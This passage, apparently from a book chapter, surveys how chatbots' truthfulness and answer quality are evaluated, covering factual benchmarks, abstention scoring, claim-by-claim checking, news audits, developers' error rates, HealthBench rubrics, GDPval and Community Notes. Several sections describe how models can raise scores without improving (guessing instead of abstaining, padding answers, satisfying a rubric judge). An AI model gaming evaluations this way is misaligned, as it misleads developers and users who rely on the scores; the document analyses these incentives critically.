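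The case for relying on users' preferences depends on when mistakes come to light. A program that crashes will often do so while the user is still comparing the two responses. Bad advice about food, medicine or the law may cause harm days or years after the vote, and the user may never connect the two. Somebody has to check the statements themselves to catch those mistakes.

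## Testing whether a system's statements are true

The simplest way to check a system's statements is to ask it questions that the evaluators can already answer. Test makers usually choose undisputed facts so that they can mark responses against an answer key. But chatbots write whole paragraphs, often about things that changed recently, so evaluators also split long answers into separate claims and check each one, and journalists and fact-checkers have begun to audit the chatbots that the public uses.

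### Questions with one right answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions aimed at common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst. Lin and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a model that learns to imitate text from the web also learns the false beliefs in it.

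These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2025 tests by Ren and colleagues, models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs. TruthfulQA also has weaknesses. It counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so evaluators have to score informativeness separately. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. A system that avoids famous misconceptions may still invent a date or a court case.

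OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 to test that second kind of error. It consists of short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer that should not change. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) says the test quickly became an industry standard, although it leaned towards particular topics and question formats. The corrected version keeps 1,000 of the original questions, some of them rewritten. Systems answer without searching the web, so the score reflects what they retained from training. In September 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Developers have since released newer models, so that ranking is a poor guide to today's systems.

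*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test with stricter rules for admitting questions. Each question must be about a fact that is either permanent, like the capital of France, or tied to a date, like the US president in 1995. A Wikipedia page must explicitly support the answer. The test makers began with questions that many users had shown an interest in, then kept only those that were difficult for models.

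Keeping only difficult questions raises the share that have a wrong answer in the key. Suppose the makers of a test start with 10,000 questions, of which 2% have wrong keys, and a strong model answers 80% of the rest correctly. If they keep only the questions where the model's answer differs from the key, they will keep 1,960 good questions and probably all 200 bad ones. Wrong keys then make up about 9% of the test instead of 2%, so hard tests need more checking than easy ones.

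### Scoring systems that can decline to answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer because it is not confident enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some errors like this are hard to prevent in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give developers a reason not to do this.

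Suppose two systems can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 25% chance of being right. The guesser gets about ten more right answers, so its accuracy is about 70%, compared with 60% for the system that abstained. It also gives about 30 wrong answers, but plain accuracy deducts nothing for them. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still score "I don't know" lower than an answer with invented details.

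They propose to deduct points for wrong answers. The test makers choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, then award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If the system's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, exactly when the system's confidence p exceeds the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3. With that penalty, an answer with a 75% chance of being right gains 0.75 points on average and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so its expected score is the same as for abstaining.

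The two systems in the example would score as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | System that abstains | System that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |

At t = 0.2, a guess with a 25% chance of being right still raises the expected score, because 25% is above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test makers to state the threshold in each question. A system can then adjust how cautious it is, and evaluators can ask the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, a good system should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those right. They would add these rules to established tests, because developers compete mainly on those, instead of creating another specialist test of hallucination (plausible falsehoods from a language model).

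SimpleQA already takes abstention into account, but in a weaker way. Its summary score is F = 2c/(n + a), where c is the number of correct answers, a is the number of questions attempted and n is the total number of questions. The system that abstains gets 120/160 = 0.75 and the guesser gets 140/200 = 0.70, so the score ranks them correctly. But a guess raises F whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. That threshold never exceeds 50%, so a system can raise its score by giving many answers that would be far too unreliable for medical advice.

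Ideally, the threshold would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which is small for a birthday and large for a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, and they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as test makers state them.

A system can also answer with a warning that it may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how well such hedges identify errors when models add them without being asked. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. The wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some questions left out necessary information, such as which person or place they referred to. When models answered these anyway,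 they stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 cases. Readers therefore cannot rely on an answer's wording to decide when to check it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation may be partly right, so a single mark for the whole answer loses most of the information. Two methods, FActScore from 2023 and SAFE from 2024, instead break the answer into atomic claims, statements small enough to be checked on their own. The procedure is roughly this:

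1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces words like "it" with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. A program retrieves evidence for each claim. FActScore looked for it in Wikipedia, while SAFE searches Google.
3. A language model compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported or not.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

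Suppose a chatbot writes a short description of the Eiffel Tower that contains these ten claims:

| Claim | Evidence supports it? |
|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | yes |
| Its builders used wrought iron | yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | yes |
| Construction began in 1887 | yes |
| Construction finished in 1889 | yes |
| Its builders intended it for a World's Fair | yes |
| It is about 330 metres tall | yes |
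| It was the world's tallest structure until 1930 | yes |
| The city always planned to keep it permanently | no |
| Workers repaint it every year | no |

The score is 8/10, or 80%. (Eiffel's permit was for 20 years, and workers repaint the tower about every seven.) A developer can see from the table which statements to correct, which a single mark would not show.

However, a chatbot can raise this score without making its answer more accurate. If it writes only "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it gets 100%. The SAFE paper therefore also measures how much information the answer gives. It sets K as the number of supported claims a reader would want, and defines recall R as the number of supported claims in the answer divided by K, capped at 1. The combined score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's claims that are supported. If K is 20, the description above has P = 0.8 and R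 = 0.4, so it scores 0.53. The one-claim answer scores only 0.10.

This creates the opposite incentive, to pad the answer. If the chatbot adds ten trivial claims, such as that Paris is in France and that iron is a metal, 18 of its 20 claims are supported and its combined score rises to 0.90, even though the two errors remain and the answer is more tedious to read. SAFE helps by dropping claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, but this requires a way to decide what is relevant.

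An answer can also mislead when the evidence supports every claim in it. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot makes ten true claims about ibuprofen, such as that it relieves pain and that pharmacies sell it without a prescription, but never mentions that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A program that checks only the claims in the reply would score it 100%, because it cannot detect the missing warning. A similar problem seems to occur in practice. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that can get the facts right but fail on context, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories.

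### Support in a document and truth in the world

Many companies use language models to summarise documents or answer questions from them. The usual test, called grounding, checks whether the supplied document supports the system's statements, not whether those statements are true.

A good grounding score does not show that the source document is correct. Suppose a café's staff handbook says that soup keeps in the fridge for ten days. A chatbot that repeats this to an employee passes a grounding test, though the advice is dangerous. If the chatbot instead says "three to four days" because it learned that figure in training, it fails the test, though its answer is safer. The test is still useful because some users, such as a lawyer asking about a contract, want to know exactly what a document says, including any mistakes.

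Grounding is also easier than answering from memory, because the evidence is in front of the system. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives results from Vectara, which sells systems for answering from documents and publishes a ranking of models on this test. Vectara found ungrounded content at a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. The chance of a false answer in ordinary conversation is much higher than these figures.

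### Audits of news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest audit of chatbots' answers about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about current affairs to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists marked the responses, which numbered nearly 3,000 according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). They judged each response's accuracy and sourcing, and whether it separated opinion from fact, added opinions of its own, and gave a non-expert enough context.

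EBU (2025) found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of responses. It found problems with sources in 31% and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. About 25% of all responses had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four gave equal numbers of responses.

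The journalists may have been too strict, since their employers compete with chatbots for audiences. Such a bias would matter more for a judgement that an answer lacks context than for an invented quotation, which anyone can look up. The 20% figure, which fewer headlines quoted, is therefore the more reliable of the two.

The audit followed a smaller one, published by the BBC in February 2025, in which the BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles. Mondo's *AI nas uči pogrešno?* reports that 51% of the answers had significant problems and about 19% contained factual errors. The EBU and BBC warn that results from many broadcasters are not directly comparable with those from one, so the difference between 51% in the first audit and 45% in the second may not reflect an improvement. The BBC's own results did improve somewhat between the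 two rounds.

There is less evidence for 2026. Markowska describes a Polish replication, presented in January, with similar results. In July the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in appeals to AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have replaced most of the models tested for those figures, so today's error rates could be quite different.

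*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report of a continuing audit of chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, researchers put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation, but some answers changed from day to day. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly allowance for asylum seekers that had been out of date since June 2025.

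One of the errors shows how hard such mistakes are to notice. On 4 August, Gemini was asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, and its answer was 12,210. That figure was the total up to 1 August (14,526) minus July's arrivals (2,316). The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August, which a reader would have to reconstruct the calculation to discover.

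Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 7,700 answers. That is plenty for testing whether a chatbot is consistent, which asking each question once cannot show. It is much weaker evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general, because the answers cover only those 22 questions, which the researchers chose themselves.

### Developers' own error rates

Developers can see what people really ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, gives error rates for responses to real ChatGPT prompts when the models could search the web:

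| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored almost the same on Vectara's test of grounding, but here GPT-4o made major errors much more often than either version of GPT-5. The first and third columns show that GPT-4o made roughly one incorrect claim per response, yet only about one response in five had an incorrect claim that counted as major. A stricter or looser definition of "major" would therefore change the second column even if the model stayed the same.

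OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which are safety reports on new models, use a harder set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details from these conversations and had the newer models respond. It then counted how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol.

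OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which errors were likely. This choice also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but different ones. On the questions that users of the first model have flagged, the second will look far better, although the two are equally reliable. If some of the flagged conversations involved Sol, the test was somewhat biased against it. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test misses the confident, plausible mistakes that also go unpenalized in an arena.

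For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also simulated the model's release. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, replaced the last response with one from the new model, and had another model label the results. The company predicted 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. It called the rate of fabricated facts very low but said its automatic labels for that category were less precise. Across the kinds of misbehaviour studied, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.5. The method is therefore better for comparing two models than for estimating how often either is wrong, but the conversations it uses are close to a fair sample of what people ask.

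Published rates can also change for reasons that readers cannot see. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's announcement first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI told her that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions. The rate may measure false claims that a model makes about its own abilities, rather than about the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of such claims on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to err, and the published rates of 4.2% and 12.2% have almost exactly that ratio.

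### Where people still disagree

All these methods replace one large judgement about an answer with many small ones, but people disagree about some of the small ones too. They may disagree about what a question means. For example, Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy and counted 2025 as correct, because the women's team won the European Championship that year. Someone thinking of the men's team would have expected 1966.

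They may also trust different sources. The original leftovers reply said that food keeps for "three to four days". The US Department of Agriculture gives the same figure, but Britain's Food Standards Agency advises people to eat leftovers within two days. A program that searches American sites would mark the claim as supported, and one that searches British sites would mark it as wrong. The agencies probably differ in how much risk they think a household should accept, and neither is mistaken about bacteria. An evaluator who picks the source therefore also picks the level of risk. Choosing a source is even harder on political subjects, where each side may distrust the other's sources.

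When experts are divided on a question, test makers usually leave it out. SimpleQA and Ren and colleagues' test of honesty both do this by design. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) uses AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that people have checked. Some of these claims are labeled "conflicting evidence", but the study kept only those the checkers had found clearly supported or refuted. Excluding disputed questions makes scores easier to interpret, but it also means a system can do very well on such tests while handling every disputed subject badly.

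Abstention scoring doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 70% of specialists favour one treatment for back pain, 30% favour another, and the answer key gives the majority's choice. At a threshold of 0.75, a system that is 70% confident of matching the key should say "I don't know". It then scores zero, the same as a system that has no information about either treatment, although a patient would learn much more from hearing what the specialists think.

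Evaluators could instead check what a system says about the disagreement. The same survey can support the claim "most specialists favour the first treatment" and refute the claim "specialists agree on the first treatment". But evaluators still have to decide how small a minority an answer may leave out. Mentioning the 30% is clearly right, but giving equal space to one dissenter in a thousand would mislead people. They must also decide whom to survey. Surgeons and physiotherapists may well give different answers about back pain, in which case the majority view depends on how many of each the survey includes.

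## Grading quality against written criteria

A program that checks claims one at a time cannot detect that the ibuprofen answer omits a warning about bleeding. A pharmacist could write down beforehand that a good answer includes this warning, and give points to answers that do. A written list of such criteria, usually with points attached, is called a rubric, and teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays.

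Supporters of rubrics think that people who disagree about an overall grade can often agree on specific points. The five raters of the leftovers reply gave it every grade from 1 to 5, but they would probably all agree that it states a storage time, doesn't ask what the food is, and tells the reader to rely on smell. The tired rater who missed the second sentence would have found it if a criterion had required him to check for it.

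*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes how finely a rubric can divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade. An analytic rubric grades each aspect of quality separately, such as accuracy or clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, so a rater decides only whether a response does something, not how well.

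### Who writes the criteria and sets the points

Criteria can come from the wording of the request, from mistakes that earlier models made, or from professional standards such as statutes. Experts write them for some tests and language models for others. Whoever writes a criterion usually also decides how many points it is worth, with negative points for things a response should not do.

The usual score is the number of points a response earns divided by the most it could earn:

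score = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σ(positive wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise.

Suppose someone with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice, and a doctor has written three criteria for grading the response: +7 if it advises urgent care, +5 if it asks when the symptoms began, and −6 if it states a wrong dose of a drug. Answer A sends the patient to hospital but gets the dose of aspirin wrong, so it meets the first and third criteria and scores (7 − 6)/12, or about 8%. Answer B asks when the pain began but meets no other criterion. A second doctor thinks getting the patient to hospital matters much more than asking questions, and would set the points at +10, +3 and −6.

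| | First doctor's points | Second doctor's points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (7 − 6)/12 = 8% | (10 − 6)/13 = 31% |
| Answer B | 5/12 = 42% | 3/13 = 23% |

The doctors agree completely about which criteria each answer meets, but B scores well ahead under the first doctor's points and A scores ahead under the second's.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical advice, in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations, some synthetic and others from people trying to make models fail. Working with OpenAI, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, decides whether a response meets each one. Model judges make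 errors when they apply criteria, and the criteria are also only useful if physicians can agree on them.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Each case was usually judged by two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The 55% to 75% agreement between physicians that OpenAI had reported looks lower, probably because its measure gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, although most are met.

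The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who answered "met" that often at random would agree 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly (0.775 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646) = 0.36. The kappa for overall helpfulness grades in HelpSteer2 was 0.39. The two figures come from different test sets and different versions of kappa, but they provide no evidence that physicians agree more about single criteria than other raters do about whole responses.

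One reason may be the kind of criteria the physicians judged. All 34 were general enough to apply to many conversations, and language models classified most of their wording as evaluative rather than factual. Judging whether a response seeks enough context, for example, calls for an opinion, while anyone can see from the text whether it "asks when symptoms began". Criteria about seeking context produced the most disagreement, at 30.0%. The thousands of criteria written for single conversations may well be easier to agree on, but the analysis did not cover them.

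Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, so correcting for strictness would change little. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the patient's message was vague or left out something important, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was unsettled. Physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine has not resolved, but they make different guesses about a patient who has not said enough, much as the third rater of the leftovers reply wondered whether the food was rice or soup. Better-written conversations would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but probably not much, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation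 in whether physicians disagreed.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, had two separate groups of physicians apply the same criteria to responses from 11 models. Agreement between the groups averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and where met and unmet criteria count equally. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the responses. The same rubric can therefore be more reliable for grading one model than another, even on the same questions.

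### Scores on the harder version

Most published scores now come from HealthBench Professional, a harder test that OpenAI released in 2026. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). In each case, a model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the test, had at least three physicians write and adjudicate the criteria for each case over three phases. They adjust scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

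They also had specialists answer every case themselves, with unlimited time and web access. The table combines the launch results, from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, with results OpenAI published in September 2026.

| Who wrote the answers | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | launch |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | launch |
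| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | launch |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September |

Answers lose points for whatever they leave out, so the physicians' score of 43.7 does not mean that their advice was mostly wrong. A busy specialist writing to a colleague may omit much that the colleague already knows. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their own work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. It scored 59.0 on the rubrics. The test cases are harder, but part of the difference must come from the two measures covering different things, since a response can be safe and accurate and still omit half of what a rubric lists. The rubric score is more useful to developers comparing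 two good systems.

OpenAI built the test and ran the Claude models on it itself. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, which is about five points above OpenAI's figure and would put it ahead of Astra. The two figures may differ because of settings, graders or adjustments for length. A lead of two or three points on this test means little unless the same people ran both models in the same way.

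### GDPval and judging the whole

In *GDPval*, another OpenAI test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), graders judge each piece of work as a whole. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, law and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An average task takes an expert seven hours.

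For a published subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation were given the request and the reference files, and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional, from best to worst. The main result is how often they rated a model's work as good as the professional's or better. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare whole pieces of work partly because experts care about structure, style and appearance as well as correctness.

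Grading this way is slow. A comparison took over an hour on average, and there were 1,980 per model, because each model completed each task three times and three experts judged each attempt. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because models' work has recognisable features and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each side wins half the comparisons, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.42, slightly above the rough figure for HealthBench's criteria. The tests are too different for a firm conclusion. To settle whether rubrics increase agreement, someone would have to ask the same experts to judge the same work with and without a rubric.

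Comparing whole pieces of work can also show why a system lost, if the experts explain their choices. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to check its layouts, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%, a result that Arora (2025) examines with sample tasks in *GDPVAL*. More recent results mostly come from adaptations of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on its own version, found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale, that means Astra would win about 44% of their comparisons, although it scored higher than Sol on HealthBench Professional.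 Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each task.

Evaluators can also combine rubrics with direct comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reran GDPval tasks with a model judge that saw a rubric for each task but still compared two pieces of work as wholes. The paper tested three different judges, and any two of them agreed on 72% to 77% of comparisons.

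### Training on a rubric

Developers can also use rubrics to train models on questions that have no answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for mathematics. They based the reward for each attempt, from 0 to 1, on a rubric instead of an answer key.

Grading against written criteria has an advantage even over a reliable answer key. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, an attempt that gets most of the way can still score 0.5 and a weaker one 0.2, so the model learns which was better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, where a lucky guess would otherwise get full marks.

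Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 questions in medicine and 20,000 in science, far too many for experts to write criteria by hand. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with about seven or eight criteria per question. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but a full correction is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric has five points for using the formula, five for recommending 150 and four for explaining why the first dose is only part of the total.

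Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these rewards and compared it with copies whose only reward was a grade from 1 to 10 by a model judge. The model trained with their best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a gain of 31% would take a score of 20 to about 26.

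The larger gain, on HealthBench, is weaker evidence than the gain on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to satisfy lists of criteria as GPT-4o-mini applies them, which a system can do without giving better advice. The GPQA-Diamond gain is harder to explain this way because that test has an answer key.

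A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Grade from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
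| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric added about eight points without a reference answer and about four with one. A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and the two together worked best. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, which could reduce what developers pay for physicians' time.

### When the parts do not add up

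The two doctors' points for chest pain show that people can disagree about the rubric instead of the grade. They can also disagree about which criteria to include. The home cook would want a criterion that rewards a short reply about leftovers, and the restaurant inspector would want one that penalises advice to smell the food. If the inspector writes the rubric, raters may agree on every line and produce a consistent score that reflects only her opinion. Their agreement would not show whether the home cook accepts the result.

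Weights may matter less in practice than in my two doctors' example would suggest.

When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked some criteria as essential and others as optional, the trained model's score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. With seven or eight criteria per question and thousands of questions, differences in weighting may largely average out, but they can still determine which of two answers a particular patient sees.

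A harder objection is that adding up scores for separate criteria can miss how well the parts of a work fit together. This is easiest to see in creative writing. A rubric for ghost stories might give points for a vivid description of the ghost, a distinctive narrator and a surprising ending. A story could earn all of these points and still be dull. Another could lose points because the ghost never appears, even though its absence is what makes the story frightening.

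The same problem can arise in medicine. Answer A earned a positive score despite giving the patient a wrong dose, because the points for urgent care outweighed the penalty. If the dose could kill, good advice elsewhere should not make up for it. An evaluator can add a rule that a dangerous dose reduces the whole score to zero, but has to foresee every such case. Even ten criteria form 45 pairs that might affect each other.

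Gunjal and colleagues' results offer some support for this objection. They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, a model judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the points. In the other, the judge read all the criteria and gave the response a single overall grade. The overall grade generally worked better, and it produced the headline gains. Criteria seem to help a judge notice what matters, even when a fixed sum is not the best way to combine them. However, the experiments covered medicine and science, and no comparable experiment has tested the objection for creative writing.

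Defenders of rubrics reply that people can at least inspect and dispute written criteria. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science questions asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the mistake and set aside four points for explaining what immulcifiers do. Anyone who reads the rubric can spot and correct this, whereas nobody would have known if the same confusion had influenced a judge's overall grade.

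Published criteria also make some disagreements easy to explore. If evaluators release the mark for every criterion, the second doctor can recalculate the scores with her own points in seconds, without asking anyone to grade the answers again. A hospital could do the same before choosing a system to learn whether its choice depends on how many points each criterion gets.

Missing criteria are harder to dispute than written ones. If the pharmacist forgets to include the warning about bleeding in the rubric, an answer without it can score 100%, and a reader who checks the rubric line by line will find nothing wrong. Rubrics written by more people with different backgrounds are less likely to have such gaps. Physicians also share a fairly clear idea of what medical advice is for, which helps them agree on criteria. People on opposite sides of a political question might write quite different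 lists, and publishing both would show where they differ but wouldn't settle which one to use.

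## Seeking approval from opposing sides

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Evaluators can ask both supporters and opponents of a raise whether they accept the reply, instead of choosing between rubrics written by each side. On this view, a good answer to a contested question has balanced approval, meaning that people on opposing sides approve of it at similarly high rates. Both sides can agree that the reply dealt with the question well while still disagreeing about the minimum wage.

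An arena's pooled votes cannot show this. The best-known system that does take sides into account checks facts on social media.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) that attaches short corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe the formula that predicts these ratings:

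r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here r̂ is the predicted rating from rater u for note n. The baseline μ is the same for everyone, and i_u measures how generous the rater is. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. i_n is the note's general helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. X publishes a note if i_n is high enough. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) gives the threshold as 0.4.

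The program estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for who is on which side. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers.

For example, suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and every rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1:

| Note | Average rating from the −1 side | Average rating from the +1 side | Viewpoint f_n | General helpfulness i_n |
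|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

If nine in ten raters are on the −1 side, A has the higher average rating, 0.82 compared with 0.79. But only B passes the threshold, so only B appears. (The real system has further checks, and it pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero.)

This rule gives each side something close to a veto. If the +1 side's average rating of note B fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the note's general helpfulness would fall to 0.25 and X would take it down. Columbia Journalism Review describes a possible case in which a note refuting an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy had reached "helpful" status when a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it unhelpful. The note lost its status about a day later. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused this, but researchers found at least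 twenty other such appeals by the same channel and one other.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

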